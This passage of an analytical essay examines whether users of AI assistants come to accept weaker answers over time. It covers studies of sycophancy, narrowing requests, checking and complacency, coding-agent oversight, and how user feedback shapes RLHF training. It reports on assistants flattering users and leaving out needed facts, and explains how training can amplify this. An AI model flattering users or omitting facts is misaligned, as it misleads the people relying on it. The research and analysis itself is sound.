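| $0.30 | $0.30 | $1.75 and $1.25 | $0.50 |
| $0.30 | None | $1.90 and $1.10 | $0.80 |
| $0.80 | $0.30 | $2.00 and $1.00 | $1.00 |
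| $0.80 | None | $2.15 and $0.85 | $1.30 |

When users correctly predict how much the assistant will flatter them, they can discount the flattery and still learn from the honest part of its advice. When it flatters them more than they expect, as in the third row, they benefit less or not at all. The two users move further apart only when the flattery far exceeds what they expected.

The evidence that people make this correction is indirect. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did, as the theory predicts if people learn from experience what to expect. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as how well they question an assistant. And the people who saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased presumably made little allowance for bias.

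### Why both results can hold

Both studies' findings could hold for the same person, because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary advice with no advice. Suppose someone would rate their conduct in a quarrel at 5 out of 7 with no advice, 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. Their rating is then a full point higher after approval than after disapproval, but only 0.2 points higher than with no advice. An ordinary assistant that approved of them but mentioned the other person's feelings might even lower the rating to 4.8.

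The kind of question probably matters too. An assistant can know more than the user about taxes or investments, so even slanted advice can contain information the user lacks. When the user asks about a quarrel, the assistant knows only what the user has told it. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no clear difference between moral tasks and others, but their moral tasks included dividing money with strangers, where people have no reputation or friendship to defend. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identity is at stake.

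In the studies, people who heard approval in a quarrel became more confident that they were right, and people who chatted about a decision became more confident that they had chosen well. The second group also gave better answers on tasks where accuracy could be checked. In both cases, a user who feels sure has less reason to ask further questions.

Learning to discount flattery is also different from learning to like it. A user who discounts routine praise has come to expect less of the assistant, as Amir did, but may want a straight answer as much as ever. Discounting only works when the user can guess how far an answer is slanted, and it can't supply a missing fact. A tenant who knows that the assistant flatters everyone may well doubt the words "You were right to leave", but that doubt won't tell them that the contract required a month's notice.

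## How requests change over months of use

Someone who finds that an assistant handles certain questions badly can stop asking it those questions. A tenant might go on using a chatbot to draft letters to the landlord but take questions about deadlines to an advice centre. The tenant's chat history would then contain fewer difficult requests and fewer complaints, even though the tenant's standard for a good answer had not changed. Users of older voice assistants seem to have narrowed their requests in this way. The evidence for language models is more mixed, and most people's habits appear to change little after their first few conversations.

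### Learning what a voice assistant can do

*Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analysed records of a smartphone voice assistant from 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers, most of them at Apple, took one request from each of about 14,000 users, and reviewers judged about 80% of the replies helpful. The researchers then compared how soon people used the assistant again after a helpful or unhelpful reply, weighting the data so that the two groups were similar in device, type of request and earlier activity.

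An unhelpful reply made people slightly less likely to return. The gap peaked at 3.2 percentage points about 24 hours later and had faded after about a week. Xiu and colleagues suggest the effect is strongest a day later because many requests are part of a daily routine, such as asking for directions to work. One bad reply seems to have little lasting effect, but a user may get many of them.

To study changes over a longer period, the researchers followed another 5,000 users for six months. They scored each request by its "perplexity", which is higher when a statistical model of typical requests predicts the words poorly. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, and "What is the UV index" scored 11.8. In the first month, new users' average score was 30% higher than existing users', but the two averages gradually converged. High-scoring requests were nearly three times as likely to get an unhelpful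 reply, so new users had a good reason to simplify their requests.

Some of the convergence may have come from people leaving. Newcomers who stayed had an average score of 7.5, while those who soon left averaged 10.6. If the two groups were the same size, the newcomers' average would fall from about 9 to 7.5 once the second group left, even if nobody changed their wording. Xiu and colleagues think that some people adapted and others left, which is plausible, but we can't tell from the averages how much each contributed.

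For users who did adapt, a lower score can also mean either that they worded the same request more simply or that they requested less information. "When is the rain supposed to start again" scored 19.5 and "Will it rain today" scored 5.9, but someone who switches to the second question may still want to know when the rain will start.

### A higher success rate from the same assistant

Suppose a user makes 100 requests a month, 60 easy and 40 hard. The assistant succeeds at 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. After a few months, the user stops making 30 of the hard requests.

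| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests that succeed | 57 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Hard requests that succeed | 16 of 40 | 4 of 10 |
| All requests that succeed | 73 of 100 | 61 of 70 |
| Success rate | 73% | 87% |

The success rate rises by 14 points only because the user has learned to predict which requests will fail and now asks easier questions. The assistant is no better, and the user gets 12 fewer successful answers. A company that tracked only the success rate would wrongly think its product had improved. A researcher who noticed the easier questions and fewer complaints might mistake this for a drop in the user's standards.

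The 30 missing requests may have gone to a colleague, a search engine or another assistant. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 312 of 408 ChatGPT users who donated data also used another AI service more than once a month. A user who seems undemanding in one company's records may therefore be asking a competitor's assistant the harder questions.

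Narrowing can also outlast the weakness that caused it. Suppose an update raises the success rate on hard requests from 40% to 90% and slightly improves the rate on easier ones. A user who still made all 100 requests would go from 73 successes to 93. A user who had dropped the 30 hard ones would go from 61 successes to 66 out of 70, and might never discover that 27 of the dropped requests would now succeed.

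### Habits that barely move

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) looked for changes of this kind among 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of the users they studied were probably new. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. An AI model labelled each conversation by its purpose, its subject and whether the user's task was complete by the end.

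Individual Copilot users changed very little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the completion rate rose by 0–2%. Changes in the user population as a whole were about three times as large. For example, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. These larger changes came mostly from newcomers, who started out using Copilot differently from earlier users, rather than from people learning to ask for more.

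The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times the size of the changes within individuals. People who became heavy Copilot users were already writing more complex messages and using it for more professional work in their early conversations. Comparing experienced users with beginners would therefore have greatly exaggerated how much experience changes people.

Hicke and Tomlinson did find one sign of narrowing. The number of different purposes and subjects people brought to Copilot fell by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarters of their use. They interpret this as a shift from exploring what the assistant can do to using it for what works. The number would also fall if people had fewer conversations on each active day.

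The changes in what people asked for make the narrowing explanation somewhat more convincing. Among the most active Copilot users, website navigation, open-ended discovery and image creation became less common, while text generation became more common. Hicke and Tomlinson also analysed WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Among its least active users, completion rates were lowest for website navigation (62%), open-ended discovery (70%) and image creation (83%), and highest for text generation (94%). If Copilot had similar strengths, its most active users were moving towards tasks it did well.

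This is only a hint, because the shifts were small and the completion labels were poor. Two people who checked a sample of conversations agreed on only 62% of them. In WildChat, the AI model often labelled a conversation "incomplete" because the user had no particular task and had written only something like "Hi". WildChat's light and moderate users also brought a wider range of tasks over time, but its records, like Chatbot Arena's, identify users only by network address.

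The study could also have missed narrowing within a category. It sorted conversations into nine purposes and thirty subjects, so someone who stopped asking hard legal questions but kept asking easy ones would appear unchanged. Averages also hide individual changes that go in opposite directions.

People's wording appears to settle even faster than their choice of tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson report a finding by Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno that WildChat users formed their habits of expression in their first three to five conversations. If so, an assistant's first few answers may shape how someone writes to it more than the next few hundred do.

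Such stable habits count against the idea that long use steadily reduces what people ask for. They are weaker evidence about what people accept, because a tenant could type the same question every year and gradually come to accept a less thorough answer.

### Failures that are easy to miss

Users have to notice when requests fail before they can learn to avoid them. This was usually easy with a voice assistant, which might open the wrong app or say that it couldn't help. Language models usually produce a fluent answer even when the answer is wrong or incomplete. Carlos, who in the first section didn't notice that an answer left out a deadline, has no reason to stop asking about tenancy law. If people also check answers less as they grow used to an assistant, they will be even slower to learn which requests to avoid.

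This may explain why some people broaden their requests instead of narrowing them. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Huemmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed a small group in an academic setting three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants relied on it most for difficult tasks, although accuracy on complex tasks was only 47.8%. In the example of the 100 requests, these participants would have kept the 40 hard ones and perhaps added more.

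People stop giving tasks to an AI assistant when the trouble is obvious. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes hour-long interviews with regular users of language models. Some participants lost trust and gave up on the AI after too much friction, while others kept adjusting which tasks they handed over. The interviews took place in 2025, so users were still narrowing what they asked for after the era of the old voice assistants.

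Experience can also encourage people to delegate more. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a tool that helps organisers coordinate, for example by assigning time slots and tracking remaining tasks. Participants' comfort with letting it plan rose from about 5 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale as they used it. The tool was designed to help them learn what they could safely delegate, and ordinary chatbots offer much less help with this.

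### Less willing to delegate personal tasks

Surveys can cover tasks that people never bring to an assistant, which are absent from its records. WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarises a study of more than 1,000 people in the United States who answered surveys six times over ten months. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and disclose information to it, especially for personally meaningful activities, but their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

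The design matches a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. IWM ran the six surveys about two months apart between September 2024 and July 2025, according to its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*. WRKdefined does not give the size of the decline, so it could be slight.

The summary interprets the decline as people learning where AI was useful and where it wasn't. Someone who has received a good cover letter and an awkward condolence note from the same assistant might well answer the survey this way. Privacy worries or fading novelty could also produce these answers. None of these explanations requires people to have lowered their standards, and the result counts against a general tendency for people to delegate more as they get used to AI. But the survey only measured whether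 people would delegate a task and didn't measure how good the work had to be.

*Tool or Social Actor?* (Klein and Utz, 2026), from the same project, examines credibility using four waves of survey data from active AI users, with 618 in the first wave and 485 in the last. Within a wave, how much people saw the AI as a social actor rather than a tool was related to how credible they found it, partly through how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent it seemed. The data did not support the same chain of effects within individuals over time.

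These results are compatible. People who enjoy using an assistant may find it more credible than other people do, even if none of them trusts it more as their enjoyment increases. The study doesn't support the prediction, which a single survey might have suggested, that people will believe an assistant more over the months if it becomes more enjoyable, though it doesn't rule out a small effect.

### Asking the assistant to decide

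People may also be poor judges of how they use AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 140,000 prompts from the chat histories of 52 volunteers. It examines when people use an assistant as an "oracle", asking it for a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question such as "Is this relationship right for me?" They could instead ask for other perspectives or for help thinking through the choice. The researchers classified requests cautiously, so asking for "a good place to start" did not count as asking the assistant to decide.

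Over time, the volunteers treated the assistant as an oracle in a growing share of their subjective personal questions. They underestimated how often they did this. After seeing a report on their own history, many were surprised and dissatisfied and said they intended to do it less.

This seems to conflict with the panel, in which people became less willing to hand over personal tasks. The volunteers may have differed from the panel's participants, and people's stated willingness may not match what they do. The measures also differ. Suppose someone asks the assistant 20 personal questions in January, including 5 that seek a verdict, and 10 in June, including 4 that seek one. The share seeking a verdict rises from 25% to 40%, although the person asks fewer personal questions and seeks fewer verdicts.

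The assistant's behaviour may also affect what people ask for. Cheng, Lam and colleagues applied their method to 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people in a longer study of sycophantic AI and found more oracle-style requests among users of sycophantic or biased models. People who get a confident, supportive verdict may learn that the assistant will give verdicts, and so ask for more of them.

The volunteers' surprise gives some support to the claim's fifth premise, that users don't notice how they have changed, but people can also underestimate a habit that has stayed the same for years. The volunteers' dissatisfaction suggests that their idea of appropriate use had not shifted to match their behaviour. Asking for a verdict hardly suggests that someone has stopped wanting direct answers, although it may mean that they now ask for fewer reasons.

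### The people who leave

Long-term studies lose participants, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Xiu and colleagues calculated how much this could distort a satisfaction survey. Suppose that 60 of an assistant's 100 users are satisfied and 40 are not, and that dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to be active when the survey takes place. The survey then misses 12 of them. In general, if *s* is the true share of satisfied users and *d* is the difference in the chance of being active, the survey finds

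$$\hat{s} = \frac{s}{1 - (1-s)\,d} = \frac{0.60}{1 - 0.40 \times 0.30} \approx 0.68$$

This simplified version assumes the number of users would otherwise stay the same. Satisfaction in the survey is 68% instead of 60%, although no user has become easier to please.

The difference of 30 points is hypothetical. The researchers measured a difference of 3.2 points after a single unhelpful reply. With that difference, the survey result would be 60.8%, an error too small to matter much. The error becomes serious if bad experiences accumulate until people give up on the assistant.

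Departures can make the remaining users look more or less demanding, depending on who leaves. The newcomers who abandoned the voice assistant had made the more unusual requests, so those who stayed seemed to have simpler tastes. The people who kept using Copilot had written more complex messages from the beginning, so its long-term users looked more sophisticated.

Panels can also lose people who still use AI but no longer answer the surveys. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports that the IWM panel shrank from 1,007 participants to 768 by the second wave and 514 by the sixth. The share of AI users in the sample stayed at about 76%, which is mildly reassuring, but people disappointed with AI could still have been more likely to leave.

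When people leave a panel, the average number of tasks its members would delegate can change even if no one has changed their mind. Suppose half of a panel would delegate six tasks out of ten and the other half would delegate two, for an average of four. If half of the keener group leaves, the average falls to about 3.3. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes analyses of the IWM panel that avoid this error by comparing each participant's answers with that person's own average. However, these analyses can't show how the answers of those who left would have changed.

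Researchers can recover some of this information by finding people who have stopped using an assistant. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who replied, 108 no longer used chatbots. The researchers kept these people in the main analysis, recording their use as zero, and found consistent results when they looked only at continuing users. The other 743 participants never answered the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction for differences between people who replied and people who didn't, but any such correction depends on assumptions about why people didn't reply.

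Studies of donated chat histories can also be skewed by who chooses to share them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* compared established ChatGPT users who agreed to a follow-up donation with those who did not. The two groups used ChatGPT about equally often, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day, so donors may be fairly typical of established users in how often they use it. But long donated histories leave out people who quit early, such as someone who gave up on ChatGPT in the first week because its answers were too thin.

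## Complacency: why users check less

People can keep asking an assistant hard questions but read its answers less closely. In experiments with older kinds of automation, busy people often stopped watching a system that behaved steadily and missed failures they could have caught. Checking less can look like a falling standard, because someone who doesn't look for gaps will accept an incomplete answer. It is sensible to check somewhat less, since checks take time and a good system rarely needs them. Studies of language models show that people check few answers, but give much weaker evidence that they check fewer over the months.

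### Busy people and steady machines

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment, in which 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

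After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one with variable reliability. When participants only had to monitor the systems, they caught failures very efficiently with either routine. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because other tasks took their attention.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed this result into a broader account of attention. When people do several tasks at once, the manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one, which seems to run well on its own. How much attention the automated task loses depends on the person, the situation and the system. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

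On this account, the tenant from the first section would be more likely to fail to notice that a deadline was missing from the answer while packing boxes and phoning removal firms than on a quiet evening. Many people use assistants because they are short of time, so this situation may be common. But a written answer stays on the screen, so a busy reader can return to it later. The experiment also suggests that users could check a consistent assistant less than an erratic one, even if the consistent one isn't especially good.

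### Failing to act and following bad advice

Researchers who study automated advice use "error of omission" for a person's failure to act because the system didn't prompt them, as when a tenant loses a deposit because the assistant's answer left out a deadline. An "error of commission" means acting on a wrong recommendation, such as paying a fee that the assistant invented.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined how people come to follow bad advice. They asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while doing two other tasks. When a part failed, an alarm came on, and most students also had an automated aid that named the fault. They could check most of its diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds.

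As the experiment went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening more than 90% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues regard this as learning to check efficiently. Checking clearly declined only for the most complex faults, where students also had to operate the controls and watch what happened. This decline occurred mainly among students whose aid carried out the repair as well as naming the fault.

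The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Eighteen students followed it, although about 93% of those working without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the eighteen had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had not. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some of the students who missed it had looked at the contradictory figures without taking them in. After a second experiment, they concluded that people may follow wrong advice because they check too little, dismiss evidence against it, or look without paying attention.

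Counting clicks can overstate how carefully users check an assistant's answers. A user can open every cited source and still not notice that the sources contradict the answer. The number of sources opened could also stay constant over time while users read them less attentively.

### How the habit of checking weakens

Manzey and colleagues describe a loop that could reduce checking over time. Each time an aid is right, people trust it a little more and put less effort into checking it. If nothing goes wrong, the saved effort encourages them to do the same again. A failure has the opposite effect. In the second experiment, 88 students used the same kind of aid, and some received up to twenty correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Failures affected them more strongly than good experiences did.

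The same loop can appear without a machine. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, describes a 2015 near miss on a British railway. After walking back from a work site unharmed while trains were running, a team of track workers assumed they could safely do so again after lunch.

The loop corrects itself only if people find out about failures. In the life-support simulation, a warning light stayed red when a student ordered the wrong repair, but chat assistants have no such light. A tenant who overlooks the missing deadline counts the answer as another success and has one more reason not to check the next one. The tenant may learn about the deadline months later, when the deposit is gone, and may not connect the loss with the assistant.

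Training only partly prevents complacency. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an alarm system that missed faults, and only told the others that failures might occur. The first group monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer errors of omission, but they were no more careful about checking the system's diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one.

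People may therefore become cautious only about the kinds of failure they have met. Someone who lost money because an assistant left out a deadline may look for deadlines afterwards but still believe an invented fee. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that general warnings can replace experience. Bahner and colleagues told their comparison group something similar to the notice "AI can make mistakes", and the group that had seen actual failures was more vigilant, at least towards the alarms.

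### Why careless reading looks like a lower standard

Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers, and 20 of them leave out something the user needs. At first, the user notices 18 of these gaps and asks for the missing information each time. A year later, the user asks only six times. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | At first | A year later, if the user reads less closely | A year later, if the user demands less |
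|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gaps noticed | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Requests for the missing information | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Incomplete answers accepted | 2 | 14 | 14 |

The assistant's records would be the same in both cases, but the two users would react differently if someone pointed out the gaps. The careless reader would object to all 14 they had missed, much as Carlos would if he learned that his answer lacked a deadline. The user who demands less has already seen 12 of the 14 and accepted them. Psychologists call these two changes a change in sensitivity and a change in criterion, and they have a method for separating them.

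Careless readers and readers who no longer want the facts also need different remedies. An assistant could help careless readers by listing what it has not covered, or by putting the most important facts where a hurried reader will see them. Such a list would do little for readers who no longer want the facts. If companies respond to a drop in complaints by shortening answers, careless readers would get fewer of the facts they still want.

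### When a check pays

The word "complacent" implies that people should have checked more. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000, arguing in a passage quoted by Aerossurance that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may lie in the system's design. Their objection is also mathematical. If a system almost never fails, the best policy may be to check it rarely, and someone who follows that policy will sometimes miss a failure. Researchers must therefore work out how often people should check before calling them complacent.

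SKYbrary's *Complacency*, a page on an aviation safety reference site, notes that the best rate of checking is hard to define for people who supervise complex systems. It adds that a missed signal does not prove that the person checked too little. The signal may have been faint, or the person may have wanted more evidence before acting.

For a single answer from an AI assistant, a rough benchmark is possible. A check pays if

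$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the answer has a serious flaw, *d* is the chance that a check would find it, *L* is the loss the user would then avoid, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, which the user values at $5, and finds 80% of flaws.

| Question | Chance of a serious flaw | Loss if missed | Expected saving from a check | Worth $5? |
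|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to recover a deposit | 2% | $1,200 | $19.20 | Yes |
| The same, from a better assistant | 0.4% | $1,200 | $3.84 | No |
| How to cook a cheap dinner | 10% | $10 | $0.80 | No |

The dinner answer is the most likely to be wrong but the least worth checking. The deposit answer is worth checking only if the rate of serious flaws is above about 0.5%. A tenant who stops checking because that rate has fallen from 2% to 0.4% has adjusted sensibly, even though one tenant in 250 will still get a seriously flawed answer. It would be complacent to stop while the rate is still 2%.

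The two tenants may have had the same experience. With a flaw rate of 2%, a user has a 36% chance of getting fifty good answers in a row. If the user notices only half the flaws, the chance of fifty answers that all seem good rises to about 61%. With a flaw rate of 0.4%, the chance of fifty good answers is 82%. Fifty apparently good answers in a row are therefore weak evidence that checking is no longer worthwhile, though they could easily feel like strong evidence.

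Whether people are judged complacent can depend on how researchers describe the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The paper applied the model to earlier data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it inefficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that complacency explained their poor performance. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the tenant's case it depends on reliability.

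In a 2012 paper summarised by Aerossurance, safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing "complacency" with two more precise ideas. Some people don't perceive a risk, and others perceive it but tolerate it. A tenant who wrongly believes the assistant never leaves anything out needs to know its error rate. A tenant who knows the error rate and still skips the check may value the ten minutes more than $5.

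### Low scrutiny from the start

Users of AI assistants rarely open the sources they are given. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which fewer than 25% of interactions on any platform involved hovering over or clicking a reference. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4.0, and participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even with systems whose references were less accurate, such as Qwen.

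These figures measure how much people checked at one time, not a decline in checking. Low checking could also be reasonable when little was at stake or participants already knew the answer was right. The figures do show that people can accept answers unchecked without months of AI use, so a researcher who found the same low rates among long-term users might wrongly blame their experience with AI.

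Attitudes towards checking can also be relaxed from the start. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested CoSLR, a tool that helps people review research literature and makes them confirm its work at fixed checkpoints. After a short interaction, 22 of 63 participants rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at 4 or 5, though the average was a neutral 3.02. Participants who expected to save more time also tended to report more trust (a correlation of 0.30), perhaps because some people are more favourable to AI in general.

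The checkpoints did not prevent this trust, but a single confirmation step takes little effort. Stronger measures can make people think before they accept an answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* cites research in which such measures reduced overreliance, but people liked them less than interfaces that let them act quickly. A company that chose its design by user ratings would tend to remove the feature that made people check.

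### Finished-looking work

How an answer looks may also affect how closely users check it. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. An AI model recorded whether each contained any of eleven behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artefact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

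| User behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artefact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Asking Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

Users put more effort into directing the work but less into questioning it. The drop in questioning is more surprising because users refined artefacts more often than other answers, and across the whole sample, users questioned Claude much more in conversations where they refined its work. In those conversations, they were four times as likely to point out missing context and 5.6 times as likely to challenge Claude's reasoning.

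One possible explanation is that people treat work that looks finished as finished. Anthropic suggests that accuracy may matter less for the layout of a web page than for a legal analysis, and that people may test a program by running it, which leaves no trace in the chat. The extra direction at the start could also explain some of the difference, because a user who has already supplied the goal, the format and several examples has less missing context to point out.

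The index compares different conversations from a single week, so it can't show that anyone became less careful. It also captures only the checks that users typed, as does Biswas and Lin's study of how users accept, check or challenge answers. A tenant who specifies the tone, length and date of a letter to the landlord, but never asks whether it needs anything else, risks getting a neatly formatted letter that omits a legal requirement.

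### Coding agents: fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users of coding tools seem to check fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. Claude Code can ask for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, or users can let it proceed without asking. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

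Experienced users did not interrupt less often, which suggests that experience did not simply make them complacent. They may instead have stopped approving every small step and begun to watch for signs of trouble. New users who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the work by refusing permission. Measuring both approvals and interruptions gives a better picture of oversight than measuring either alone.

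A rise in interruptions per turn still doesn't prove that people look more closely, because turns can differ in length. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain twelve. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the new user averages one interruption per 100 actions and the experienced user averages 0.75. In this invented case, the experienced user intervenes more often per turn but less often per action.

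Assistants' turns seem to be longer when users know more about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt from a novice set off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about twelve actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Tests or other firm evidence confirmed success in 28% to 33% of sessions with at least intermediate expertise, compared with 15% of novice sessions. Handing over longer stretches of work can therefore coincide with good results.

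However, Anthropic's rating of expertise partly reflects scrutiny, because the AI model that assigned it considered what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected Claude's mistakes. Users rated as experts were therefore, almost by definition, people who checked the work in some way. The data show that such people can delegate a great deal, but not that delegating makes anyone careful.

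Neither set of figures shows how individual users changed. The approval and interruption rates compare users with different amounts of experience. If wary users gave up on Claude Code early, automatic approval would be more common among those who remained, even if nobody had changed their settings. The expertise figures compare sessions, and the mix of work changed during the seven months they cover. For example, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and writing became more common. People probably check a repaired program differently from a written summary.

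### Following people over time

The three-wave survey by Huemmer and colleagues could be read as evidence that participants verified less over six months. They became less confident that they could prove an answer correct for difficult and complex problems. On the most complex ones, their belief in an answer exceeded actual accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, while their confidence that they could prove it was 13.8 points lower than their belief in it.

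Users can lose confidence in their ability to verify answers without checking them less often. A less confident user may have stopped practising, but may also have learned how hard AI answers are to verify. That would give the user a more accurate view of their own ability and could make them more cautious. Not all participants abandoned other sources, and a growing share described a routine of thinking about the problem, searching the internet, asking ChatGPT and then working further on the result.

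That share rose from 14.3% in the first wave (three of 21 people) to 39.1% in the third (nine of 23), but these samples are small. The middle wave had 36 participants. Some people left between waves and others joined, so the averages describe a changing group. Huemmer and colleagues did not test statistically whether the differences could be due to chance. The survey is a reason to look for a decline in checking, but it does not establish one.

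*It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, did follow the same people over time. Twelve professional usability evaluators each completed five sessions over three weeks, about six hours in all, analysing videos of people using products. They worked on some videos alone and on others with one of two AI assistants, which the researchers had set up to resemble a novice and an experienced colleague.

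Evaluators were more likely to watch each video twice in early sessions and once in later ones. Examining the evidence less closely need not be complacency, since professionals who have learned how a tool works and what to look for may need only one viewing. To call the change complacency, researchers would have to show that a second viewing still caught enough problems to justify the time.

Trust was high in the first session, fell in the second, and recovered in the third, after which it stayed up. The evaluators could not tell the novice assistant from the experienced one until the second session. They eventually rated the experienced assistant as more trustworthy and efficient, and they did better analysis with it. The novice assistant was less useful for getting the work done, but it prompted evaluators to question its suggestions.

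## How shifted standards enter the training of the next model

Developers use people's reactions to an assistant's answers to train its successor. If users came to accept less complete answers, training would do less to make the next model's answers complete, and that model might lower users' standards further. Researchers and companies have reported parts of this loop, but nobody has shown all of it.

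### From a rating to a release

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising the assistant. With release added, a full round looks like this:

1. People rate answers or choose between two of them.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a second program that predicts how much people would like any given answer.
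3. The developer adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
4. The developer tests the new version, often by giving it to some users and comparing their reactions with other users', and then releases it.
5. Users get used to the new version, and their reactions supply the ratings for the next round.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the third step. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer *y* is

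$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer optimises. Any trait that is over-represented among high-reward answers becomes more common. The paper is about sycophancy, but the proof also covers omission.

Suppose a model gives full and thin answers equally often. The reward is the share of users who approve, and β is 5. In the last column, the developer also adds 0.1 to the reward for thin answers because they are shorter and cheaper to produce. All the numbers are invented.

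| Users' acceptance threshold | Approve a full answer | Approve a thin answer | Thin answers after training | Thin answers if brevity earns 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| Lower | 95% | 90% | 44% | 56% |
| Higher | 80% | 20% | 5% | 8% |

A lower threshold removes most of the pressure towards full answers, but it doesn't by itself make thin answers more common. That happens only if something else in the reward favours them, such as speed, cost or a pleasant tone. A higher threshold increases the pressure towards full answers. The effect also depends on how common thin answers were at the start. If 2% of the model's answers were thin, even the least favourable case in the table would raise the share only to 2.6%.

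If users approve 90% of thin answers because they read carelessly and overlook the gaps, the reward model learns from the same approval rate as it would if they had lowered their threshold, even though these users still want the missing facts.

This feedback loop won't necessarily make completeness fall indefinitely. Suppose a 10-point drop in completeness lowers users' threshold enough that the next model loses another 2 points. If each later loss is also a fifth of the one before, the total loss levels off at 12.5 points. Completeness would keep falling only if each round's loss were at least as large as the last.

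### Training on hearts and edits

Meta has tested a fairly direct version of steps one to four. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart from the user. They combined this prediction with a safety score and a helpfulness score learned from trained annotators' choices, then tried two weights for the heart prediction.

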